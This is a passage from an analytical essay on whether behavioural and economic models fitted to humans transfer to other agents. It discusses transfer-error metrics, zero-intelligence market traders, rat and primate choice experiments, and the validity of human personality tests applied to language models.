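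The restrictiveness score depends on the situations and on which behaviour the analyst treats as conceivable. Prospect theory's score rises to 0.50 for gambles with three possible prizes, so a good fit there would be more impressive. Dropping the rule that better gambles get higher values raises the original 0.29 only to 0.35. That looser standard may be right for a new kind of mind, since the analyst has less reason to assume that such a mind prefers more money to less.

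An older measure of restrictiveness, due to Reinhard Selten, is the fraction of possible data sets that a model fits exactly. Einsiedler points out that this measure fails for formulas with a few adjustable parameters, because each can exactly fit only a vanishingly small fraction of possible data sets. They all therefore count as maximally restrictive, including those that come close to fitting nearly every data set.

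Centaur, a language model fine-tuned to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, is at the flexible extreme. *Not Even Wrong* (2025), a critique of its use as a theory of the mind, objects that Centaur could model any behavioural data, including data that did not come from humans. This is a good objection if the evidence for Centaur is that it fits human data well after training on human data. The objection is weaker if researchers stop training and test the model's predictions of a different agent, because even a very flexible model makes definite predictions once its parameters are fixed, and those predictions can be wrong.

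### Scoring a theory without fitting it

Einsiedler applies that idea to economic theories. Fitting a theory to one part of a data set and testing it on the rest guards against overfitting, but the parameters are still estimated from that data set. Einsiedler instead draws parameter values at random from the range that earlier studies suggest is plausible, and averages the prediction error over many draws. That average replaces the model's error in the completeness formula.

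On the same experiment's gambles over gains, prospect theory kept 66 percent of the completeness it had achieved by fitting, and expected utility kept 85 percent. Disappointment aversion, a theory that gives extra weight to outcomes worse than the gamble's overall value, kept 3 percent. Each percentage is relative to the theory's own fitted completeness, so expected utility was not necessarily the most accurate. The disappointment aversion result shows that a theory can fit people after calibration and still give almost no guidance about the next group.

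Einsiedler's measure of restrictiveness has two parts, one for the formula and one for the range of parameter values:

$$r = 1 - (1 - r_{\text{form}})(1 - r_{\text{values}})$$

If the formula scores 0.3 and the parameter range scores 0.8, the total is $1 - 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.86$. For the three theories Einsiedler tested, the formulas ruled out little, and the parameter ranges ruled out most of what the formulas left open. Researchers who keep the formula but refit its parameters to a program therefore lose most of what made the theory restrictive. If they keep the human parameters, they get a real test, but those parameters are the part of the theory most likely to be specific to humans.

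Einsiedler also asks analysts to declare a theory's scope, the situations it is meant to cover, and gives the theory credit only within that scope. Suppose an analyst gives people and programs equal weight, and a theory's completeness is 0.9 for people and −0.3 for programs. If its proponents apply it to both, its weighted completeness is $0.5 \times 0.9 - 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.30$. If they apply it only to people, its weighted completeness is $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$. Extending a theory to agents it predicts worse than the baseline therefore lowers its score.

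### Transfer error

The most direct way to measure portability is to calibrate a model in one place and test it in another. Andrews and colleagues define three quantities for this. Write $M_T$ for the data used in calibration, $S$ for the data from the target domain, $\rho(M_T)$ for the prediction rule that a method $\rho$ produces from $M_T$, and $e$ for average error. Then

$$\text{transfer error} = e(\rho(M_T), S)$$

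$$\text{normalised transfer error} = \frac{e(\rho(M_T), S)}{\min_{\hat\rho} e(\hat\rho(S), S)}$$

$$\text{transfer deterioration} = \frac{e(\rho(M_T), S)}{e(\rho(S), S)}$$

Some groups are harder to predict than others, so normalised error divides the transferred model's error on the target by the error of whichever method best fits the target's own data. Deterioration divides the transferred model's error by the error of the same model after refitting to the target. Suppose a model calibrated elsewhere has an error of 12 on the target, refitting would reduce this to 10, and the best available method has an error of 8. Normalised error is then 12/8 = 1.5, and deterioration is 12/10 = 1.2.

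Deterioration measures how much the analyst would gain by collecting data from the target, so a model with low deterioration can still predict poorly. For example, a model with an error of 30 both before and after refitting has a deterioration of 1 but a normalised error of 3.75.

Nobody can calculate these numbers for a domain without data, so Andrews and colleagues forecast them from domains that have data. With 44 groups of subjects, there are 44 × 43 = 1,892 ways to choose one group for calibration and another for testing. They calculate the error for every pair and take the 5th and 95th percentiles as the ends of a forecast interval.

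How often will that interval contain the error for a new group? Suppose a 45th group comes from the same source as the others. There are now 45 × 44 = 1,980 pairs, and the error of interest is equally likely to be any of them. The analyst has seen 1,892, and at least 95 percent of those lie at or below the 95th percentile. Even if all 88 unseen errors lie above it, the new error stays below with a probability of at least 0.95 × 1,892/1,980, or about 91 percent. The lower end works the same way, so the whole interval has a guaranteed coverage of

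$$2\tau\,\frac{n-r}{n+1} - 1 = 2 \times 0.95 \times \frac{43}{45} - 1 \approx 0.82,$$

where $n$ is the number of known domains, $r$ is now the number used for calibration, and $\tau$ is the percentile at the upper end.

### The test on 44 groups of people

The 44 groups came from 14 papers, and 30 of the groups, from different countries, came from a single paper. Subjects in each group had stated certainty equivalents for gambles with two prizes. Andrews and colleagues compared expected utility and prospect theory with two flexible machine-learning methods. A random forest sorts gambles into small sets using yes-or-no questions, predicts the same value for every gamble in a set, and averages the predictions from many such sortings. Kernel regression bases its prediction for a gamble mostly on the answers to similar gambles.

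Within a single group, the flexible methods did slightly better. Each flexible method had a lower error than both economic theories in 38 of the 44 groups. Prospect theory's error averaged 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's averaged 1.21 times.

When the models were transferred across groups, their ranking reversed. Both had a normalised error of 1.02 at the 5th percentile, but at the 95th the error was 2.62 for prospect theory and 6.42 for the random forest. Treating each paper as a single domain gave a similar result, so the 30 groups from one paper did not explain the difference. Calibrating on three groups instead of one narrowed the gap but did not close it.

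The forest transferred poorly because it faced gambles unlike those it had seen, not because it had learned quirks of one group of people that did not hold in the next. Andrews and colleagues checked this by repeating the analysis on only the 30 groups from a single paper. Of these, 29 had answered the same 27 gambles, and the other had answered 23 of them. The methods' intervals for transfer error were now indistinguishable. The groups still differed in how they responded, but the forest handled those differences no worse than prospect theory did.

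Extending the earlier toy example shows that two models can have the same error on a familiar gamble but very different errors on a new one. A decision tree fitted to the one known answer, 3 dollars for an even chance of 10 dollars or nothing, predicts 3 dollars for every gamble. If a second person values the same gamble at 4 dollars, expected utility and the tree both predict 3, and both have a squared error of 1. Now suppose a new gamble pays 20 dollars with a one-in-ten chance and 10 dollars otherwise, and someone values it at 11 dollars. Expected utility's squared error is below 0.1. The tree's is 64, because it still predicts 3 dollars, which is less than the worst prize.

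The full data fit this explanation. In three groups, every gamble offered the same two prizes with different probabilities. A simple rule predicted that the forest's error would be 5.47 times prospect theory's when the calibration data came from one of those three groups, and 1.43 times otherwise.

The experiment supports using economic structure to predict choices on new gambles, but offers much less support for using it to predict the choices of new agents. A program that responds to familiar gambles differently from people is an example of model shift, where prospect theory had no clear advantage even among humans.

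### When the target comes from somewhere else

The 82 percent guarantee assumes that the new group comes from the same source as the old ones. Andrews and colleagues relax this with a number, $\Gamma$, that limits how different the sources can be. Let $\mu(S)$ be the probability density of a data set $S$ under the source of the known groups, and $\nu(S)$ its density under the source of the target. The assumption is that for every possible data set,

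$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \le \frac{\nu(S)}{\mu(S)} \le \Gamma.$$

If $\Gamma$ is 1, the sources are identical. If it is 3, no data set is more than three times as likely, or less than a third as likely, to come from the target's source as from the known one. The guaranteed coverage becomes

$$2\tau\,\frac{n-r}{n+\Gamma^2} - 1 = \frac{81.7}{44+\Gamma^2} - 1$$

for $n = 44$, $r = 1$ and $\tau = 0.95$.

| $\Gamma$ | $44 + \Gamma^2$ | Guaranteed coverage |
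|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 82% |
| 3 | 53 | 54% |
| 5 | 69 | 18% |
| 10 | 144 | none |

The full interval's guaranteed coverage falls to zero when $\Gamma$ reaches about 6.1. An upper limit on the error alone still has guaranteed coverage of about 28 percent at $\Gamma = 10$. To guarantee 80 percent coverage for the full interval at $\Gamma = 10$, researchers would need about 1,800 groups instead of 44.

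Once $\Gamma$ exceeds 1, these percentages also do not apply to the interval from 1.02 to 2.62. The analyst must first give more weight to the known groups that resemble the target's source, which moves the ends of the interval. Choosing these weights requires knowing the ratio $\nu(S)/\mu(S)$ for each group. If the analyst knows only $\Gamma$, the safe choice is the weights that make the upper end as high as possible.

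The data from the 44 groups do not determine $\Gamma$. A small value may be reasonable for another university in a country already sampled, but there may be no finite value for a new kind of mind. For example, suppose a program always reports the exact expected payoff of each of 25 gambles. If a person would do this with a probability of one in ten for each gamble, independently, the chance of one person doing it for all 25 is one in $10^{25}$. The program does it every time, so the ratio of the program's probability to the person's is $10^{25}$. The program has zero probability of giving any other set of answers, so the ratio for every ordinary human set is zero. Zero is below $1/\Gamma$ however large $\Gamma$ is, so the assumption fails for every finite $\Gamma$.

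The comparison between methods is more robust than the guarantee. For any $\Gamma$, and for every percentile from the median upwards, prospect theory's worst-case upper limit is no higher than the random forest's. But Andrews and colleagues derive this result by reweighting errors they observed among people. Reweighting cannot produce an error that none of the 44 groups showed, and a non-human agent may well make one.

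### Is structure itself evidence of transfer?

There is good reason to trust simple, structured models in new settings. A restrictive model could easily fail to fit the data, so one that fits has probably captured something real. If it also fits several domains with the same parameters, the fit is unlikely to be due to chance. Similarly, Liang cites Gechter and colleagues, who found that structural economic models led to better recommendations than flexible methods for cash-transfer programmes in new places. But this reasoning supports only structure common to the sampled domains, all of which were human in these studies.

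Some simple models transfer badly even among humans. The level-1 model of games assumes that a player expects the opponent to move at random and chooses the best reply. It predicted play in existing laboratory games very well. Fudenberg and Liang then trained an algorithm to find games where the model was likely to fail, and the model did predict poorly when people played them. Liang notes that the games experimenters choose for the laboratory may share special structure. A model can therefore do well across many published experiments because their designers chose similar games.

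Structured theories also differ greatly from one another. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition in which models were trained on 210 problems and then predicted people's choices in 60 new ones. Of the 20 entries, the only one that used no behavioural theory came 16th. A purely behavioural model came second, close behind a hybrid of theory and machine learning.

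Both leading entries built on BEAST, a model in which people respond mainly to expected payoffs and to the chance of regretting a choice. Plonsky and colleagues compared it with older theories by estimating how many people an experimenter would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next person better than the model did. On problems without feedback, the number was about 15 for BEAST, 7 for a version of prospect theory with random error, and less than one for the priority heuristic, which compares gambles one feature at a time. The priority heuristic was the simplest of these theories and predicted choices least accurately.

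Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, found a case that runs against the result from the 44 groups. They took models trained on a laboratory study of 150 problems and tested them on an online study of more than 13,000. The figures are squared errors in the predicted share of choices, multiplied by 100:

| Model trained on laboratory choices | Error on new laboratory problems | Error on online problems |
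|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 0.98 | 2.53 |
| Random forest with psychological features | 1.10 | 1.76 |
| Neural network | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| Neural network with added noise | 1.43 | 1.53 |

BEAST did better than the random forest in the laboratory but worse online. This result comes from one pair of data sets, compared with 1,892 pairs of groups, and the forest also drew on some theory, since its inputs included quantities that psychologists had found to matter. Still, it shows that the more structured model does not always transfer better, even between two groups of people.

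The last row of the table suggests that the models went wrong because online participants split more evenly between the gambles, even when one was clearly better. Thomas and colleagues therefore assumed that some of them were guessing and that the rest chose as in the laboratory, with extra random error. This assumption nearly halved the network's error on the online data but made its error on the laboratory data much larger. The models had lacked information about the online participants that a better theory of gambles would not have supplied.

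Flexible methods do well when their training data cover the situations they will face. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision making* (2025) reports more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 games, a much wider range than in earlier data sets. A neural network trained on these decisions predicted people's choices better than the leading theories. Because the training games vary so much, the network is less likely to have to extrapolate when it predicts choices in a new game, which the forest did poorly in the gambling data.

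Much recent work combines theory with machine learning. *Teaching Economics to the Machines* describes a network trained first on data simulated with an economic model and then on real option prices. The network substantially outperformed both the economic model and networks trained on data alone. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025) reports that a hybrid built on BEAST predicted choices well in experimental settings it had not seen, even where BEAST alone predicted poorly. A theory can evidently help a flexible method transfer even when the theory itself is inaccurate, so a hybrid's success is weak evidence that every part of its theory is true.

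A stricter test checks whether a predictor has learned how one agent's choices relate to each other. *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour* (2026) hides all of a person's choices in one area of economic behaviour and has a single fixed predictor forecast them from that person's other choices and from data on other people. Seeing the person's other choices must improve the forecast, and the improvement must shrink when the experimenter shuffles those choices among participants. Shuffling leaves the average answer to each task unchanged, so a predictor that knows only the averages would forecast equally well. The same test, run on a collection of AI systems with a predictor trained on people, could show whether the systems share people's links between different kinds of choice, even if their average choices are very different.

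## Predictions that rest on constraints and predictions that rest on psychology

Some regularities in economic behaviour may depend little on how the agent thinks. A budget limits what any buyer can afford, an auction's rules determine which bids win, and a firm that keeps losing money closes. If such constraints alone produce a regularity, it should hold for rats and programs as well as for people. An analyst could then predict it without first studying the target's choices, which would avoid the extrapolator's circle. Loss aversion and a preference for fairness, by contrast, depend on the agent's psychology, so there is less reason to expect them in other kinds of agents.

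### Becker's random consumers

The economist Gary Becker made the best-known case for this view in a 1962 article, *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory*. Textbooks derive the law of demand, the rule that people buy less of a good when its price rises, from consumers who choose the best bundle they can afford. Becker replaced them with consumers who pick a point on their budget line at random. A consumer with income $I$ who spends a share $\alpha$ of it on a good with price $p$ buys $\alpha I/p$ units. Peck (2006) writes the average purchase as

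$$\bar{x} = \frac{\bar{\alpha}\, I}{p},$$

where $\bar{\alpha}$ is the average share. If every share from zero to one is equally likely, $\bar{\alpha}$ is one half. With an income of 100 and a price of 1, purchases range evenly from 0 to 100 units and average 50. When the price rises to 2, they range from 0 to 50 and average 25.

Individual consumers need not obey the law of demand. One who draws a new point after the price rise has a one-in-four chance of buying more than before. But the average over 100 consumers is almost certain to fall, because the expected drop of 25 units is nearly eight times its standard error. The expected average is also what a single consumer would buy if they maximised a Cobb-Douglas utility function, a common textbook form under which the best plan is always to spend a fixed share of the budget on each good. An analyst therefore can't tell from average purchases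 whether the buyers are maximising anything.

Becker also considered inert consumers, who go on buying what they bought before until they can't afford it. Someone with an income of 100 who always buys 30 units still buys 30 when the price rises from 1 to 2. At a price of 4, they can afford only 25 units, so they have to cut back too.

Still, the budget alone does not guarantee the law of demand. Suppose a buyer with an income of 100 wants the good because it is expensive, and spends 20 percent of its income on it at a price of 1 but 80 percent at a price of 2. Its purchases rise from 20 units to 40, and it stays within its budget. Becker's result therefore also needs a weak assumption about the agent, namely that the share of income it spends on the good does not rise fast enough to cancel the effect of the price change. Random and inert consumers satisfy this assumption because neither responds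 to the price as such.

Becker's consumers also take prices as given. According to Econlib, the economist Israel Kirzner replied in print the same year that a market can reach equilibrium only if some participants act purposefully, because someone has to raise the price when goods run short.

### Traders that bid at random

In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested how much purpose the traders need. They used a double auction, in which buyers post bids and sellers post asks at any time, and they trade when a bid meets an ask. *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) describes the design. Each market had 12 traders. Buyers knew only what a unit was worth to them, and sellers knew only what a unit cost them. In some markets the traders were graduate business students. In others they were programs that proposed random whole-number prices between 1 and 200, without memory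 or learning. Gode and Sunder called these programs zero-intelligence traders and made two versions. The unconstrained version could propose any price in the range, while the constrained version could not propose a price at which it would lose money.

Gode and Sunder measured allocative efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders obtained. Across five patterns of supply and demand, it was close to 99 percent for the students and the constrained programs, and around 90 percent or lower for the unconstrained programs. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, recalls that he and Gode suspected a software bug had caused the result and spent months looking for one.

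The experiment grew out of a course in which students first traded by hand and then wrote programs to trade for them. Sunder says the programs had little in common with one another or with how their authors had traded. Prices in the students' own market had settled in the low eighties, near the theoretical range of 82 to 86 dollars. The programs' prices were more volatile but settled within that range. A model of how each student traded would have predicted that student's program poorly, but the theoretical prediction for the market still held.

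*Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (Tubaro, 2009) gives an example in which five buyers value a unit at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five sellers have costs of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The best outcome pairs the three buyers with the highest values with the three cheapest sellers, for a total gain of (10 + 8 + 6) − (1 + 3 + 5) = 15. If the buyer at 10 instead trades with the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 7, and so on, nobody loses money but the total gain is only 5. Efficiency is then 33 percent, so refusing losses is not enough to make the market efficient. The auction helps by giving priority to the highest bid and the lowest ask. A constrained buyer who values the unit at 10 bids 5 on average, and one who values it at 2 bids 1, so the buyer with the higher value usually wins even though both bid at random.

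A simpler market makes it possible to calculate how much particular rules contribute. One seller has a cost of 0, one buyer values the unit at 1, and both propose random prices between 0 and 1. The bid is at least as high as the ask half the time, so expected efficiency after one round is 50 percent, as Sunder reports. If the buyer and seller can try again when they fail to trade, expected efficiency rises to 75 percent after two rounds and 99.9 percent after ten.

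Rival buyers create a different loss. Suppose the seller takes the highest bid and there are very many rivals, each of whom values the unit at $\beta$, which is less than 1. Their highest bid will be close to $\beta$. The keenest buyer bids less than that with probability $\beta$, and when the unit goes to a rival the loss is $1-\beta$. The expected loss is

$$\beta(1-\beta) \le \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

A rival who values the unit at 0.1 rarely wins, and one who values it at 0.9 often wins but wastes little, so the expected loss is 0.09 in both cases. This trade-off keeps expected efficiency at 75 percent or above, which matches Sunder's lower bound for a basic price system. Letting sellers post asks as well raises the bound to 81 percent. The trade-off comes from the rule that higher bids win, without any trader considering it.

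### Where the market result breaks down

The constrained random traders resembled people less closely in prices than in efficiency. In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat report that the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for the random traders and 1.70 for people. The random traders' prices tend to approach the equilibrium late in a period, because the buyers willing to pay the most and the sellers willing to accept the least have usually traded and left. But the wide swings return when the next period begins. A program that used past bids and asks to estimate how likely its offers were to succeed had a median of 1.74, so stable prices appear to need some learning, though not much.

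Researchers disagree about random traders' average prices. Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, found that these could be far from equilibrium when supply and demand were asymmetric. *A single-item continuous double auction game* (2012) cites later work that supports Gode and Sunder, including an argument that Cliff and Bruten's analysis is based on a mistake. Even if that work is right, the fivefold difference in price variation remains.

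The traders' strategies also affect who gets the gains. According to *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021), random traders' individual profits differed more from theoretical predictions than people's did. Extending Tubaro's example shows how large the effect on each side can be. At a competitive price of 5.50, buyers and sellers gain 7.50 each. If the sellers agree to charge 8, only two units change hands, for a total gain of 14, so efficiency is still 93 percent. But the sellers now get 12 and the buyers get 2. A prediction of high efficiency would be correct, but it would not show that the buyers had lost most of their gain.

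Gjerstad and Shachat mainly object to the word "constraint". Gode and Sunder described the ban on losing trades as a budget constraint, which the market enforces. An exchange can stop a buyer from bidding more money than it has, but not from bidding more than the unit is worth to it, because the exchange doesn't know that value. Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that the ban is instead an assumption that the trader accepts only trades that leave it no worse off. Tubaro similarly concludes that zero-intelligence traders have more than zero intelligence. I think the objection succeeds, because both kinds of program traded under the same market rules and only the one that refused losing trades reached 99 percent.

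The random traders have been most useful as a baseline. If a pattern appears among them, human psychology isn't needed to explain it. Ladley describes two successes of this kind. The first involved price ceilings set above the equilibrium price, which change how people trade even though in theory they should have no effect. Random traders reproduced five of the seven effects that researchers had attributed to people adjusting their strategies. In the second, a model with random orders explained 96 percent of the variance in the gap between the best bid and the best ask on the London Stock Exchange.

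Other institutions depend more on their participants. Mandler (2013) shows in *Irrationality proofness* that existing mechanisms for steering a game's players towards a good outcome are sensitive to irrational players, and proposes more robust alternatives. An analyst therefore has to make the case for each institution separately.

### Selection arguments

Competition might also make agents behave rationally without reasoning their way to it. Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that markets keep the firms that happen to make profits and remove the rest. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists may therefore treat firms as if they maximised profit. The blog Fresh Economic Thinking applies the same idea to property developers, arguing that the market sorts their investments by trial and error. Biologists can make a similar argument about animals, with offspring in place of profit.

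But selection need not favour an expected-payoff maximiser. Take a gamble with an even chance of winning one and a half times the stake or losing the stake, which is the 150-or-100 gamble for a stake of 100. An investor who maximises expected payoff stakes everything in every round, and has a chance of only 1 in 1,024 of having any money left after ten rounds. An investor who stakes a fraction $f$ of its wealth each time has a long-run growth rate of

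$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1+1.5f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-f),$$

which is highest at $f = 1/6$ and gives growth of about 2 percent a round. Over many rounds, investors who stake a sixth will own nearly everything. An observer might call them risk averse, although selection for growth is enough to explain their caution.

Selection also needs time, and agents whose habits last long enough for it to act on. A firm that has been through several recessions has met that condition, unlike a newly written program. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments that used Becker's random consumer as the rival hypothesis, and judges the as-if defence weak in several senses even for human consumers.

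### Demand in rats and capuchins

Becker's prediction can also be tested on nonhuman animals. Kagel, Battalio and colleagues (1975), in *Experimental Studies of Consumer Demand Behavior Using Laboratory Animals*, let two rats choose between root beer and Tom Collins mix by pressing levers. The number of presses allowed served as income, and the amount of drink per press set the price. When the experimenters reduced the amount of one drink per press and increased the amount of the other, they adjusted the number of presses so that the rat had just enough to get its previous combination of drinks. The rats shifted towards the drink that now gave more per press. They shifted in the same direction when choosing between food and water, but much less.

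Budgets can also change how strongly an animal prefers one good to another. *Budget Constraints Affect Male Rats' Choices between Differently Priced Commodities* (van Wingerden, Marx and Kalenscher, 2015) reports that rats' sensitivity to price depended on whether the experimenters compensated them for the price change. Compensated rats made choices at a higher rate and were more likely to pick their preferred good again.

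Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos (2006), in *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?*, taught capuchin monkeys to trade tokens for food. At first, one token bought one slice of apple or one piece of another treat. Later, it bought two slices of apple or one piece of the other treat, and the monkeys received fewer tokens. Allen, Dziewulski and Rehbeck (2021), in *Making sense of monkey business*, reanalysed the choices of three of the monkeys. The table compares their averages with those of a Becker consumer choosing at random from the same budgets.

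| Monkey | Apple slices before | Apple slices after | Random consumer before | Random consumer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG | 6.08 | 9.00 | 6 | 9 |
| FL | 5.64 | 13.86 | 6 | 10 |
| NN | 5.00 | 12.80 | 6 | 10 |

All three bought more apple when it became cheaper, as Becker would predict. AG's averages were almost exactly those of the random consumer. FL's response was about two and a half standard errors larger than the budget change alone would produce. NN's was larger too, but with only ten rounds at the new prices, the difference could be chance.

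Allen and colleagues also tested whether the monkeys were rational. They rejected strict utility maximisation for AG and FL, because some of each monkey's individual choices contradicted others, but could not reject it for NN. They could not reject a weaker standard, which applies only to average choices, for any of the three. But Becker's random consumer also meets the weaker standard. In AG's case, its average bundle after the price change is nine slices and 4.5 treats. That bundle would have cost 13.5 tokens before the change, when only 12 were available, so choosing it later is consistent with the earlier choice. Most earlier studies of animal rationality used average choices, and passing that standard is weak evidence that an animal was maximising anything.

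### Loss aversion in capuchins

Chen and colleagues also looked for loss aversion. One experimenter showed a monkey one piece of apple and half the time added a second. Another showed two pieces and half the time took one away. Both gave one or two pieces with equal probability, so an expected-payoff maximiser would be indifferent between them. If the monkey's reference point is the amount it sees first, then under prospect theory the first experimenter offers a possible gain and the second a possible loss. The monkeys chose the first experimenter in roughly 70 percent of trials. In a further experiment, both experimenters always gave one piece, but one showed two beforehand. The monkeys avoided that experimenter in roughly 80 percent of trials.

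*On Loss Aversion in Capuchin Monkeys* (Silberberg et al., 2008) offered a simpler explanation. Taking a piece away before handing over the rest takes time, so the monkeys may have been avoiding the delay. Three further experiments, with monkeys and people, fitted this explanation. The original choices are therefore weak evidence of loss aversion, though capuchins may still be loss averse. As with the gambling rats, the researchers also had to guess what the animals counted as a loss.

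Some departures from expected utility theory may be older than humans. Battalio, Kagel and MacDonald (1985) reported in *Animals' Choices over Uncertain Outcomes* that rats violated the theory in ways that resembled known human violations. A pattern that depends on how an agent thinks can still carry over to a related species that thinks in a similar way.

### Chimpanzees in games

In *Chimpanzees Are Rational Maximizers in an Ultimatum Game*, Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007) gave 11 chimpanzees a simplified ultimatum game. The proposer chose between two fixed divisions of ten raisins, such as eight for itself and two for its partner, or five each. It pulled the chosen tray part of the way, and neither animal could eat unless the responder pulled it the rest of the way. Responders accepted nearly every offer that gave them anything. When people played a similar game for money, they rejected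 an eight-two split about 44 percent of the time if the proposer could have offered five each. The chimpanzees behaved more like the small-scale societies that accepted low offers than like Western students.

Proctor and colleagues (2013), in *Chimpanzees Play the Ultimatum Game*, tested six chimpanzees and 20 young children and reached the opposite conclusion. The proposer picked one of two tokens, one for an equal split and one for a split in its own favour, and the partner had to hand the token to the experimenter. Proposers mostly chose the equal split when they needed the partner's cooperation, and the selfish one when the partner was passive. Jensen and colleagues replied that no responder had refused an offer, so the experiment provided no evidence that chimpanzees reject unfair ones. The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because Proctor's clearest finding is about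 proposers and the other study's is about responders. It remains unclear why the proposers were generous if no partner ever refused.

The results were different in competitive games. In matching pennies, two players each choose left or right. One wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose the matcher earns 3 for a match on the left and 1 for a match on the right, while the other player earns 2 for any mismatch. In equilibrium, the mismatcher must choose left with a probability $q$ that leaves the matcher indifferent, so $3q = 1-q$ and $q = 1/4$. The matcher chooses each side half the time. Raising the matcher's reward on the left therefore changes the mismatcher's behaviour, a result that isn't obvious and that random play would not produce.

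In *Chimpanzee Choice Rates in Competitive Games Match Equilibrium Game Theory Predictions* (2014), Martin and colleagues had six chimpanzees play three such games on touch screens. The chimpanzees' choice frequencies were very close to equilibrium and shifted as the theory predicts when the rewards changed. Two groups of people, who also began without knowing their opponents' rewards, were further from equilibrium. Six animals are a small sample, but in this study a derived model predicted chimpanzees better than it predicted people.

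### Drawing the line in advance

The animals' response to prices is a successful prediction for the constraint view, because Becker published the argument 13 years before the rat experiment. The rest of the evidence fits the division less neatly. Human-style rejection of unfair offers did not appear in chimpanzees, as one might expect of a psychological trait, and loss aversion in capuchins is unsettled. But no budget or rule forces a chimpanzee to play near equilibrium or to accept two raisins. Someone who already knew the results could classify both behaviours as responses to incentives, and so as effects of constraints, or as features of chimpanzee psychology. The division makes no predictions when used this way, because it can fit any outcome.

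An analyst can separate the two kinds of prediction before seeing the data by running random agents under the same rules as the target and checking whether they produce the regularity. Random agents produce demand that falls as price rises. They produce high efficiency in a double auction only if they refuse losing trades. They don't produce equilibrium play in the lopsided version of matching pennies, because they choose left half the time. They would also refuse half of all positive offers rather than accept every one. A prediction that fails this test may still be right for the target, but it needs support from evidence about how the target chooses.

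A prediction that passes this test can still fail, as the buyer who wants expensive goods and the sellers who fix prices show. They respond to the situation in ways that random agents cannot, and cleverer agents have more such responses. Before applying the efficiency prediction to a new trading program, an analyst would have to check that the program refuses losing trades and does not coordinate with its rivals. To predict its price path or share of the profits, the analyst would need data on how it trades.

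## Whether a test built for humans measures the same thing in an AI

Much of the data on how AI systems behave comes from tests that psychologists and teachers designed for people. A behavioural model built on test data relies on the same assumptions as the tests. Suppose an analyst finds that people who score high on an extraversion questionnaire accept more gambles, and builds a model that predicts gambling from the score. To apply this model to an AI language model, the analyst has to give the AI the questionnaire. The AI will get a score, but if the score reflects something other than extraversion, the prediction has no basis, even if extraversion makes every kind of agent gamble more.

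*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) compares giving an AI a human test to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean the robot was dead.

### Measurement invariance

Measurement invariance is the condition that a test's items relate to the measured trait in the same way in two populations. Researchers usually check it with a factor model,

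$$x = \tau + \Lambda\eta + \varepsilon.$$

Here $x$ is the list of a respondent's answers and $\eta$ is the respondent's traits, which nobody observes directly. The loadings $\Lambda$ give the effect of each trait on each answer. The intercepts $\tau$ are the expected answers when every trait is at zero, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else that affects the answers. Full invariance requires that two respondents with the same traits have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to:

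$$F(x \mid \eta, \text{group}) = F(x \mid \eta).$$

Researchers test weaker versions in three steps, which *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as survey respondents, sets out.

| Level | What must match between the groups | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items go with which trait | The answers do not reflect the same set of traits |
| Metric | The loadings | An item says more about the trait in one group than in the other |
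| Scalar | The intercepts | Total scores are not directly comparable |

Suppose people's answers to an extraversion item on a five-point scale follow $x = 3 + 0.8\eta$ on average, where $\eta = 1$ is one standard deviation above the human mean. A person at that level answers 3.8. If a program has the same intercept of 3 but a loading of only 0.2 instead of 0.8, it would need a trait level of 4 to give the same answer. If its loading is 0.8 but its intercept is 3.8, a program at the human mean would look as extraverted as a person one standard deviation above it. In that case, the item could still help rank programs that share the intercept, but comparing their answers with people's would be misleading.

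### Agreeing with everything

Personality questionnaires often pair statements with their opposites, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the scorer reverses answers to the opposite statements by subtracting them from 6. A very extraverted person answers 5 and 1, which become 5 and 5, for an average of 5. An agent that strongly agrees with everything answers 5 and 5, which become 5 and 1, for an average of 3. The agent looks moderately extraverted, although its answers contain no information about extraversion. It would also average 3 if it gave any other answer to every statement. Human averages on one widely used questionnaire run from 2.89 to 3.66, so the agent would also look like a fairly typical person.

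Before reverse-scoring, half the difference between the two answers measures the trait, and their average minus 3 measures the tendency to agree. The person scores 2 on the trait and 0 on agreement, while the agent scores 0 on the trait and 2 on agreement.

An earlier paper by the same group, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), measured this tendency with a 50-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits. It subtracted the average score on reversed items from the average on ordinary ones, which would give 4 for the agent above. People averaged close to zero, GPT-4 scored 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5. GPT-4's score was not statistically distinguishable from the human range, but it was higher than the scores of 89 percent of the people.

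*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 models with 20,993 people on a 300-item questionnaire. It split each respondent's answers into a trait and a response bias. Bias accounted for 9 to 16 percent of the variance in people's answers and 81 to 90 percent in the models'. Excluding five models that gave the same answer to every item weakened the pattern but did not reverse it, and the bias did not disappear in larger models. On this evidence, a difference between two models' extraversion scores mostly reflects how readily each agrees with statements.

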